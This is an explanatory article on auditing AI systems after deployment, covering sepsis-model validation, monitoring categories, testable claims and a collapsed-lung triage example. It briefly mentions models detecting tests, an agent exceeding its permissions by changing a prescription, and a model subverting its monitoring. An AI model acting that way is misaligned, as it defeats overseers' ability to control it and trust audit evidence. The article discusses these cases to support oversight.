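# Auditing AI systems against their intended use: monitoring after deployment and what audit reports should contain

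## What does it mean to audit an AI system against its intended use?

An audit of an AI system against its intended use systematically checks whether the system performs as its supplier says, for the people and in the setting the supplier intended, and whether its use or behaviour has gone beyond that. Auditors use tests from before release and measurements taken while the system is in use, and the two sets of results can differ widely.

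The Epic Sepsis Model performed worse in one hospital's evaluation than its developer had reported. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a healthcare software company, released the model in 2018 to warn clinicians early, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, which they reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

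The raw counts show worse performance than that figure suggests. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Only 843 of the alerts, about 12%, were correct, so clinicians would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Much of the gap arose because the two sides defined a correct prediction differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition.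 Epic's figure was accurate under its own definition, but it did not measure what hospitals needed to know.

Outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), so the Michigan result was not a fluke. Epic released a second version in 2022, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The second version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86. But when the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

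### Models, systems and who answers for them

The model here is the formula that turns a patient's data into a score from 0 to 100. The system is the model plus everything needed to use the score: the feed of laboratory results, the threshold for an alert, the screen where the alert appears, and the routine nurses follow in response. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia to catch 60% of cases, even though each site had first tuned the model on its own records. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss more patients, and studying the formula would not reveal why.

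The distinction matters even more for general-purpose models, which other companies build into their own products. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that benchmarks, the most common tests of AI, do not measure the larger systems and workflows around a model.

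Epic is a provider, an organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The hospitals are deployers, which use the system in their own work. Both terms come from the EU's AI Act, and the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur publishes the legal definitions. An organisation can be both, such as a bank that builds a credit model for its own lending.

The intended use is the use for which the provider supplies the system, including the users, people, setting and conditions. EU law calls this the "intended purpose", and the definition in the European Commission's text of the AI Act draws on sales material and promotional statements as well as the instructions and technical documents. Broad claims in a brochure can therefore widen the range of uses for which a provider is responsible.

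A claim is a testable statement about how the system performs in its intended use, such as the AUC Epic reported for its model. An acceptance limit is the worst value of a measure at which the system still counts as fit for that use. Someone has to set it in advance, because almost any result can look tolerable afterwards. Ground truth is the correct answer used to judge an output. For Epic's model, it is whether the patient really had sepsis, which proved hard to determine.

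### Evaluation, monitoring and audit

Evaluation before release happens under controlled conditions. Rao and colleagues argue that it is not enough because the same input can produce different outputs from one run to the next, real users behave in ways that testers did not foresee, and some models can detect that they are being tested. Monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement after the system has gone into use. Rao and colleagues include partial use, so a trial on one ward would qualify. Among other things, monitoring can reveal drift, which is a change over time in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and correct answers, or in the system itself.

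An audit covers both kinds of measurement, compares them with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Definitions differ on how independent the auditor has to be. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes independence in its definition. A 2026 book by the Marquand House Collective, quoted in *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026), defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" for a system, without specifying who performs it. Diakopoulos would call the work an "evaluation" or "assurance" when the product team does it. It seems more useful to treat independence as a matter of degree that affects the assurance level, meaning how much confidence an auditor offers in a conclusion given the evidence and access behind it.

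*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) separates the evidence that developers disclose from what auditors can find by experiment once they have access to the system. An auditor who only reread Epic's validation of its first sepsis model might well have confirmed the arithmetic and missed the problem, which emerged only from new measurements using a different definition of sepsis.

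### Where the practice comes from

Makers of medical devices have worked this way for decades. US federal law requires them to maintain "design controls", which are documented procedures for ensuring that the finished product matches its intended use. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) explains that the intended use also determines the level of scrutiny, so a tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant is in the highest. By the same logic, the same image-recognition algorithm carries very different risks when it looks for tumours than when it looks for cats. Manufacturers record a device's development in a design history file and, once it is on sale, keep looking for safety problems through post-market surveillance.

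Banks came to this kind of auditing because they depended on statistical models. In April 2011, two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, widely known as SR 11-7. The guidance rests on "effective challenge", critical analysis by informed people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. Validation had three parts: a review of the model's design, ongoing monitoring, and a comparison of its outputs with what happened. Banks were to review each model at least once a year.

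The regulators said internal auditors should judge whether all this work was comprehensive, rigorous and effective, without repeating it, and that staff who had validated models should not take part in that judgement. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Rao and colleagues, still lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing among the open questions. The banking approach, in which some people measure the model and others check how they do it, is a good starting point, but it needs changing for AI because test methods are less settled. Benbouzid and colleagues therefore let auditors devise their own tests where the developers' tests have gaps, though this makes audits harder to compare.

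SR 11-7 is no longer in force. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps validation, monitoring and the separate role of internal audit, but drops the yearly review. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, though the agencies plan to ask for public input on how banks use them.

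Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, applied these traditions to AI in 2020. Their framework has five stages (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection), and the documents from each stage make up the audit report. A company's own staff carry out the audit before launch, while the company can still abandon the product. Benbouzid and colleagues objected that this ties the method to internal auditors and to one phase of a system's life. Their alternative, which they tried in two pilots, also suits outside auditors and ends by specifying what will trigger the next audit, such as a fixed date or the system's move into a new social context.

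### What each stage of the lifecycle leaves behind

An AI system goes through specification, validation, release, operation, change and retirement, often returning to an earlier stage. An auditor who arrives late depends on what people kept from the previous stages.

The specification stage should produce a statement of purpose, the requirements that follow from it and some assessment of whom the system might harm. Auditors need these documents to judge the system's results. Raji and colleagues warn that such documents are often scattered among teams or do not exist, and that auditors sometimes have to make the product team write them retroactively. Documents written retroactively are weaker evidence, because by then the team knows how the system turned out.

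Validation, which checks that the system meets its specification, produces test plans, descriptions of the data, results and a list of known weaknesses. Benbouzid and colleagues count more than 20 ways to express the quality of a machine-learning system, many of which conflict. The auditor therefore has to ask whether the measure suits the intended use before asking whether the score is high. Asking this helps the auditor find choices like Epic's use of billing codes.

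The release stage produces the instructions for use, the sales material and a record of who approved the launch and on what conditions. The conditions are worth reading closely because even one that sounds minor can affect many patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the second version of its sepsis model during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. At Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis cases occurred under those circumstances, so those patients had no reliable prediction before sepsis set in.

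Operation produces logs of inputs, outputs and alerts, and of eventual outcomes if someone collects them. The Federal Reserve and OCC also wanted banks to analyse overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or reverse an output, because a high rate often means that the model needs revision. However, the system can influence the records used to assess it. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which would make the model appear more accurate than it is. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which reduces this concern but does not eliminate it.

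Whoever changes a system should keep a version history and, ideally, test the old and new versions on the same cases. The four health systems did this. The second version triggered the alerts while the first kept scoring in the background, and the second did better at every site.

Retirement is easy to neglect. EU law distinguishes withdrawing a system, which stops further supply, from recalling it, which gets it back from deployers or disables it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). An auditor wants to know when a system was retired, who was notified and where copies still run. Old versions can stay in use after a new release. In August 2025, three years after the second Epic model came out, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first. The 2011 guidance had banks keep recently retired models in their inventories, but the 2026 text mentions only models in development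 or in use.

### Shortfall and excess

A shortfall is performance within the intended use that falls below a claim or an acceptance limit. Excess is use, ability or action beyond the intended use or beyond what anyone assessed. The Federal Reserve and OCC made a similar distinction when they attributed model risk to errors in a model, judged against its purpose, and to the misuse of models that may be sound.

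Epic's first model performed worse at Michigan than Epic had claimed. The second performed as well as claimed, but clinicians who wanted to catch sepsis within the next 12 hours would face 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. Whether that is a shortfall depends on whether the hospital had set a limit on false alarms before switching the model on.

One of the three kinds of excess is use outside the stated scope. Raji and colleagues imagine a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth, and note that it could be misused if someone takes smiling as a sign of good feeling. A bank's model can also leave its scope without anyone deciding to change its use, because the customers or the market have changed. In these cases, the auditor's finding is the out-of-scope use itself. Poor results there are not a shortfall, since the provider claimed nothing about them.

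Another kind is an ability that no one assessed. Suppose a company sells a language model for drafting letters, and the model turns out to be able to write working attack code. Even if nothing has gone wrong yet, the provider judged the risk from an incomplete list of what the system could do, and so did every deployer who relied on that judgement.

The risk of an AI system acting beyond what anyone authorised arises mainly with agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a browser or a database. If an agent is only permitted to read patients' records but changes a prescription, it has exceeded its authority, even if the new prescription is better. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how to tell whether a model is trying to subvert its monitoring. Such subversion would be especially serious because it would damage the evidence an auditor relies on.

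One event can produce more than one kind of finding. If a customer gets attack code out of the letter-drafting product, the use is out of scope and an unassessed ability made it possible. The auditor should record these as separate findings, each with its own criterion, evidence, consequence and required response, because the deployer can restrict the use but the provider has to assess the ability.

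### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues sorted monitoring into six categories, using three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The questions in the table are theirs; the examples apply them to a sepsis alert.

| Category | Question | Example for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of sepsis cases caught, share of alerts that prove right |
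| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Late laboratory results, hours without scores |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | How often nurses dismiss alerts, and why |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Tampering with the data behind a score |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether the hospital follows the rules for such software |
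| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Effects on antibiotic use across many hospitals |

Most people who ask whether an AI system "still works" have the first row in mind. A sepsis model could maintain its AUC for years while nurses learned to dismiss its alerts. Its functionality figures would still look good, but patients would not benefit. Checking only the first row also does not question the intention behind the system. Raji and colleagues compare this with a power plant that runs reliably but pollutes the land around it.

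The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, and do not correspond neatly to shortfall and excess. A late laboratory feed is an operational fault that shows up as missed cases. Use outside the stated scope may appear under human factors, when someone finds out who the users really are, or under compliance, as a breach of the provider's terms. Workshop participants said many organisations do not monitor for such breaches, so a provider that tracks only the first row can miss this kind of excess.

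## How must an intended use be written so that it can be audited?

A provider might say that its X-ray tool "supports faster and more accurate emergency care". No measurement could prove this wrong, because the provider has not said which patients benefit, what the tool is faster than, or what error rate is acceptable. Before anyone can audit the tool, someone has to restate this purpose as claims that measurements could prove wrong.

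In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) lists what whoever makes a claim must specify before looking at any evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. In Zhao's example, a firm whose AI agent emails documents states that a person approves every external email. The rewritten claim is that, for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, a signed-in person had approved sending that file to that recipient beforehand. Three logs would settle it: the agent's own, one from the server that issues permissions, and one from the gateway that all external email passes through. If the server's log is complete, a single email without a permission contradicts the claim. If a necessary record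 is missing and nothing else contradicts the claim, the verdict is "undecidable", not a pass.

The new claim is narrower than the old one because it excludes emails without attachments and allows a person to approve a whole batch at once. A claim usually has to be narrowed somewhat to make it testable, but an audit report should include both versions because a firm could otherwise advertise the broad claim and audit the narrow one.

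Claims about performance need more detail. The checklist in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) includes the target population, the conditions of use, explicit exclusions, the measures and their acceptance thresholds, and what the system needs from its surroundings, such as particular sensors or a human overseer. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) advises auditors to define the claim and the decision criteria before they choose a test. Starting from an available test is easier, but its developers built it with a particular use in mind, which may not be the one being audited.

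### A worked example: flagging collapsed lungs

As an invented example, a hospital uses a tool that looks for collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. In this condition, air leaks into the space around the lung, and a severe case can kill quickly. The hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week of adults in its emergency department, and 20 of them (2%) show a collapsed lung. Radiologists used to read the images in order of arrival. The tool flags suspicious images and moves them to the front of the queue.

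The provider claims a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that the tool flags 90% of images with a collapsed lung. It should therefore flag 18 of the 20 positive images each week and miss two. The provider also claims a specificity of 95%, meaning that the tool leaves 95% of images without a collapsed lung unflagged. Of the other 980 images, it should leave 931 unflagged and wrongly flag 49. Radiologists would see 67 flags a week, of which 18 would be correct, giving a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 27%.

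Overall accuracy would be a poor measure here. The tool gets 949 of 1,000 images right, or 94.9%, but a tool that never flagged anything would score 98%. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a skin cancer app with an advertised accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app could come close to that figure by never reporting a case.

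A full set of claims for the tool would look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Get patients with a collapsed lung seen sooner |
| Version | 1.0, with the alert threshold the provider supplied |
| User | Radiologists and emergency doctors trained to read chest X-rays |
| Population | Patients aged 18 or over, about 2% of them with a collapsed lung |
| Setting | A hospital emergency department, day and night, about 1,000 images a week |
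| Input | One digital chest X-ray, taken from the front or back |
| Output | A flag for suspected collapsed lung, or no flag |
| Permitted action | Read flagged images first; a doctor still reads every image, and nobody diagnoses or rules out a collapsed lung from the flag alone |
| Ground truth | The agreed reading of two radiologists who have not seen the tool's output |
| Sensitivity | Claim 90%, acceptance limit 85% |
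| Specificity | Claim 95%, acceptance limit 90% |
| Waiting time | Claim: patients with a collapsed lung wait less time for a first reading than the comparator; acceptance limit: no longer than the comparator |
| Comparator | Reading in order of arrival |
| Subgroups | Women and men; under 65 and over; portable and fixed X-ray machines; the sensitivity limit applies to each |
| Exclusions | Children, side views, scanned film, patients who already have a chest drain |

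The permitted action largely determines how much harm an error does. If the flag only reorders the queue, the two patients whom the tool misses each week wait somewhat longer. If the hospital stopped reading unflagged images, those patients might go home untreated, even though the tool's sensitivity would be the same. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues draw a similar distinction for melanoma. A system that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that supplements visits to a general practitioner might be acceptable with lower performance.

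The claim and the acceptance limit serve different purposes. At a sensitivity of 87%, the provider's claim would be wrong but the tool would still be fit for use. Below 85%, the hospital would miss more than three cases a week on average, which it decided in advance was too many. Someone has to choose that limit by weighing missed patients against false alarms, because no formula produces it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want providers to document that reasoning along with the number.

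The rule also has to account for uncertainty. The acceptance criterion for EFAI PNXXR, a real collapsed-lung tool, required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to exceed 80%, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes regulatory summaries. The interval is roughly the range of true values that fits the test results. The measured sensitivity was 97%, with an interval of 94% to 99%, so the tool passed easily. Applying the limit to the measured sensitivity instead would make the test easier to pass, especially with few positive images.

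Exclusions deserve suspicion because they can improve a score without improving the tool. Innolitics' *ClearRead Xray Pneumothorax* describes another real product, which is only for collapses of 5 mm or larger. There may be good clinical reasons for this limit, but smaller collapses are also harder to see. An auditor should ask how many patients each exclusion removes and whether the deployer's staff can recognise an excluded case. In this example, a 5 mm limit would be hard to apply, because nobody knows the size of a collapse until someone has read the image.

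The population entry needs a figure for how common the condition is. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) cleared a tool from the South Korean company VUNO that flags collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs. Its collapsed-lung test used 716 scans, of which 242, about a third, were positive. The tool had a sensitivity of 95.45% and a specificity of 96.41%, which corresponds to 231 correct flags and 17 false ones, a precision of 93%. If the sensitivity and specificity were the same in the invented emergency department, where only 2% of images are positive, precision would fall to about 35%. Doctors who expected nearly every flag to be right would instead find that most were wrong.

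### How providers state an intended use

The EU's AI Act holds a provider to the "intended purpose" that its own documents and sales material describe. The current text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines performance as a system's ability to achieve that purpose, so a provider must state what its system is for before it can say how well the system performs.

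The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. One example is a tired doctor treating an unflagged X-ray as an all-clear. The instructions may forbid this, but the provider of a high-risk system still has to evaluate the risk. An auditor can therefore check the provider's files for a list of likely misuses and evidence about what happens when people commit them.

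For high-risk systems, the Act requires much of what the claims table contains. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose. The instructions must give the expected level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and the circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also cover input requirements and performance for particular groups. The technical documentation must identify the version, justify the choice of metrics and include signed and dated test reports. But the Act sets no numbers, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standards or case law on what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act also does not clearly separate a claim from an acceptance limit, so a provider could give deployers one accuracy figure without stating how far below it the system's accuracy can acceptably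 fall.

For US device law, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines "intended uses" as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for a device's labelling. Evidence of that intent can include advertising, spoken statements, the device's design and the circumstances of its distribution. A firm does not acquire a new intended use merely by knowing that doctors use its cleared device for something else. If the collapsed-lung provider learned that hospitals were running its tool on 15-year-olds, that knowledge alone would not make children part of the intended use in the US, though an advertisement aimed at children's hospitals might. In the EU, the provider would have to consider the practice as a foreseeable misuse.

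As part of the intended use, US regulators also ask for "indications for use", which specify the condition and the patients. VUNO's are quite precise. The software analyses adult chest X-rays for two named findings and helps to prioritise the reading list, and users should not base clinical decisions on its results alone. The word "adult" still leaves some doubt about adults under 22, since the test images came from patients aged 22 and over. The regulation for this class of device, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, calls for results with confidence intervals and a summary broken down by relevant factors such as imaging equipment. VUNO's public summary reports that every subgroup beat the target but gives no figures for any of them, so a hospital whose patients are mostly over 80 could not check the claim for that age group.

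Makers of automated vehicles use an "operational design domain", the set of conditions under which a driving system is designed to work. SAE International, an engineering standards body, includes geography, time of day, weather and road type among these conditions. A domain might cover driving below a certain speed on city streets in dry weather. This is useful because sensors and maps can check many of the conditions during the drive, so the vehicle can stop or hand over control when it leaves the domain. Other systems could use similar checks. The X-ray tool, for example, could read the patient's age from the image file and reject a child's scan. An operational design domain does not establish how well the system works within those conditions, so it still needs accompanying performance claims and limits.

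Forensic laboratories have a similar concept. Software for analysing mixed DNA samples is supposed to have an "operational range", meaning the kinds of sample for which the laboratory has shown acceptable performance. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) cites two US federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, in which judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside that range. The laboratory has to define the range in writing before a court can apply it in this way.

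Model cards are short documents that describe a model's purpose, data, test results and limitations. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019, and many developers now publish something similar. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023), written for the EU's data protection board, includes a version with entries for intended purposes, context, human roles, training data, measures and the effects on different groups, but none for an acceptance limit. The accompanying questions are more demanding. They cover whether the provider has documented the purpose in quantitative as well as qualitative terms, and whether it has identified contexts where the system is unsuitable. An accurate model card can still give an auditor no basis for failing the model, because it reports a score without committing anyone to a minimum.

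### Why usage policies give auditors little to test

Companies that supply general-purpose models have a harder time stating an intended use, because the same model may write poems, translate contracts and debug software. Their usage policies mostly list what customers must not do, such as develop weapons or commit fraud. An auditor can test whether the provider enforces those prohibitions, for instance by submitting forbidden requests and counting refusals. But almost everything else is permitted, with no stated population, comparator or limit.

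Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose chatbot to summarise radiology reports, and one summary in 50 turns "no collapsed lung" into "collapsed lung". That error rate would be dangerous, but it would not breach a typical usage policy, and the provider made no claim about radiology summaries. High scores on published benchmarks would not give an auditor a standard for these summaries either, because they only describe performance on the benchmark.

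An overall score across all uses would not solve this. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out that teachers planning lessons use these models very differently from software developers, so an audit of global performance must be handled carefully. It is more practical to write claims for each product built on the model. The hospital, or the company that sells it a summarising tool, can specify the reports, the readers and the tolerable rate of reversed findings. The model's provider would then have to supply the facts about the model that those claims depend on, including its version.

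### What happens when nobody fixes the criterion

Leaving out the acceptance limit can make an audit impossible to fail. Jin and colleagues studied five audits of DNA software, all of which could count as compliant with ASB 018, a US standard for such work. The standard defines validation partly by reference to "predetermined specifications" but never requires laboratories to write any. The reports said that results for people who had contributed to a sample "should be high", without saying how high. One found false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". That rate may be tolerable for difficult samples, but a defence lawyer and a prosecutor might well disagree about that, and neither could point to a limit that the software had failed to meet.

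Even precise numbers do not settle a dispute if people choose the measure afterwards. COMPAS scores criminal defendants in the US on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it discriminated against Black defendants because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, an auditing tool called AVOIR validated both claims, each under its own definition of fairness.

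Some invented numbers show how both sides can be right. Each group has 1,000 people, and the tool gives only high or low scores.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 500, of whom 300 reoffend | 200, of whom 120 reoffend |
| Low scores | 500, of whom 100 reoffend | 800, of whom 160 reoffend |
| Reoffending rate after a high score | 60% | 60% |
| Reoffending rate after a low score | 20% | 20% |
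| People who do not reoffend but had a high score | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |

A given score indicates the same chance of reoffending in both groups, as Northpointe would want. But people who do not reoffend are three times as likely to have had a high score in group A as in group B, which is ProPublica's complaint. This happens because 40% of group A reoffend, compared with 28% of group B. When the rates differ, no imperfect tool can fully equalise both measures, so more data would not have ended the argument.

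Fixing a criterion in advance would have forced the courts or the developer to choose one and defend it before they knew whom the results would favour, though it would not have shown which side had the better idea of fairness. Applying the sensitivity limit to every subgroup, as in the collapsed-lung table, is such a choice. Precision can still differ between women and men if collapsed lungs are more common in one group, but the auditor should not report that difference as a breach.

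### What if the stated use is the wrong one?

A system can satisfy every claim in its table and still do harm because the provider chose the wrong target. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented the best-known case in 2019. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) uses it to criticise conventional audits. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

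Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. If the intended use had been "predict next year's costs", an auditor could have compared predicted with actual costs, found a good match and passed the algorithm. Galdon Clavell concedes that auditing an existing system does not prompt anyone to ask whether it should exist.

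The objection is right about audits that only check a system against its own target, but it is weaker against audits that also test whether the target fits the purpose. The health systems wanted to find patients who needed more care, so "cost represents need" was a testable claim. Obermeyer's team tested it by comparing how ill Black and white patients with the same score were. An auditor could do the same, but only if the intended use states both the purpose and the quantity the model predicts. Ragnedda and Ruiu similarly want audits to name the proxies, explain why they represent the social goal, and record who chose the objective and which alternatives they considered.

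The collapsed-lung table includes a waiting-time claim for this reason. Sensitivity and specificity measure whether the tool flags the right images, but the hospital bought it so that patients would be seen sooner. The US regulation for triage software lists improved time to review as an example of triage effectiveness. If radiologists already read every emergency X-ray within ten minutes, the tool could meet both accuracy claims and make almost no difference to patients.

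## How is performance measured when the right answers can be obtained?

To check the claims for the collapsed-lung tool, the hospital needs a record of what the tool did with each image and reliable confirmation of whether the lung had collapsed. Emergency X-rays are a fairly easy case because a doctor reads every image and some patients go on to have a CT scan or a chest drain. When answers arrive late or never, as with a loan that might default in five years, providers have to use weaker estimates.

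Few providers plan to collect the right answers, even when they could get them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The FDA had not settled on a method either. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked companies and hospitals which measures, data sources and triggers they already use.

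### What to record for each case

For the X-ray tool, a usable log would contain at least the following:

| Record | For the X-ray tool | What the hospital can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The image, the type of machine, the patient's age and sex | Break results down by subgroup and spot images outside the intended use |
| Version | The tool's version and alert threshold | Connect a change in results to an update |
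| Output | The underlying score as well as the flag, with the time | Work out what a different threshold would have done |
| Failures | Images that the tool rejected or never received | Count the patients who got no result |
| Human response | When a doctor opened the image, and what the report concluded | Measure waiting times and find out whether doctors ignore flags |
| Outcome | The agreed reading, and any later scan or chest drain | Calculate sensitivity and specificity |

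The times need to come from synchronised clocks, as *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends. If the tool's clock runs ten minutes fast, a flag that helped a doctor will appear to have come too late.

Failures can easily go unrecorded. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, a language-model tool that turns audio from medical appointments into draft entries for the patient's record. During tests, 6.6% of its attempts to write a note hit at least one error, but automatic retries raised the share of completed notes to 99.6%. A log of only the finished notes would have left out most of those errors.

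Some patients' records usually can't be linked to their later outcomes, and these patients are rarely a random sample. For example, someone with a severe collapse may move to a specialist hospital whose records the first hospital can't access. The first hospital should therefore report how many cases it could not link and how many of those the tool had flagged.

### Who supplies the right answer?

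The claims table specifies, as the right answer, the agreed reading of two radiologists who have not seen the tool's output. One reader would be cheaper, but small labelling errors have large effects when a condition is rare. Suppose a single reader finds all 20 collapsed lungs each week but also wrongly reports a collapsed lung in 1% of the 980 clear images. That adds about ten false positives, and the tool correctly leaves nearly all of them unflagged. The hospital would count these as misses and calculate a sensitivity of about 62% for a tool whose real sensitivity is 90%.

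Human answers can often be wrong. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI models that extracted quality measures from hospital records. When the AI and the human staff disagreed, the human was wrong nearly half the time. A third reader can settle such disagreements, but reviewing only disagreements won't catch a faint collapse that the tool and the first readers all missed. The hospital should therefore also have someone re-read a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

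When the output is a document, there may be no single right answer. For Hyperscribe, 20 clinicians wrote 1,646 sets of scoring criteria for 823 appointments, with two working independently on each appointment. This took 919 hours, including training. Across seven versions, the median score rose from 84% to about 95%, mostly in one step when the team moved to newer language models. The clinicians found treatment plans hard to reduce to criteria, so the scores are weaker evidence about that part of a note. Several of the researchers, including the lead, also work for Canvas Medical, which makes the tool.

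Shah and colleagues also analysed 107 comments from clinicians using the tool, and the share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% to 30% in three months. This is encouraging, but it does not measure how often the tool made errors, because clinicians chose when to comment and some may have stopped reporting familiar faults.

### How many collapsed lungs are enough?

A measured sensitivity is an estimate, and its margin of error depends on how many collapsed lungs the hospital has checked. For a 95% confidence interval, a common approximation is:

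n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of confirmed positives, p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. With p at 0.90 and d at 0.05, n is 138.3, so the hospital needs 139 positives, which takes seven weeks at 20 a week. Specificity is much quicker to estimate because one week provides 980 clear images, enough for a margin of about 1.4 percentage points.

Seven weeks may still be too short to show that the tool meets its acceptance limit. Suppose the hospital requires the lower end of the interval to be above 85%. With 139 positives, a tool whose true sensitivity is 90% would pass only about a third of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the hospital would need about 360 positives, which would take 18 weeks to collect.

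Measuring performance on a subgroup takes longer. If a tenth of the positives come from portable X-ray machines, the hospital sees two a week and needs about 70 weeks to reach 139. By then the provider may well have released a new version. Running the tool on stored images from earlier years would be faster, but would not test the live feed. Pooling data from several hospitals also helps if the tool works about equally well at each. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry called Assess-AI that collects results from imaging tools, including ones for collapsed lung, and lets hospitals compare their figures with those of similar institutions.

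Several X-rays of the same patient add less evidence than the same number of X-rays from different patients. If the tool misses a faint collapse on Monday, it may well miss the same collapse on Tuesday, so the interval has to allow for repeat images.

Even a small subgroup can be enough to show that a model performs much worse for some patients. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Marcelle Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's model at three hospitals in the Boston area. The model caught 62% of sepsis cases overall, but only 19 of 54 (35%) in patients under 34. The confidence interval for the younger group runs from roughly 24% to 49%, so the model clearly did worse for them. The AUC did not show this gap, because it measures how well the model ranks patients within a group and ignores where the alert threshold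 falls. It was actually higher for the under-34s (0.87) than for the over-69s (0.75).

### Why checking only the flags hides every miss

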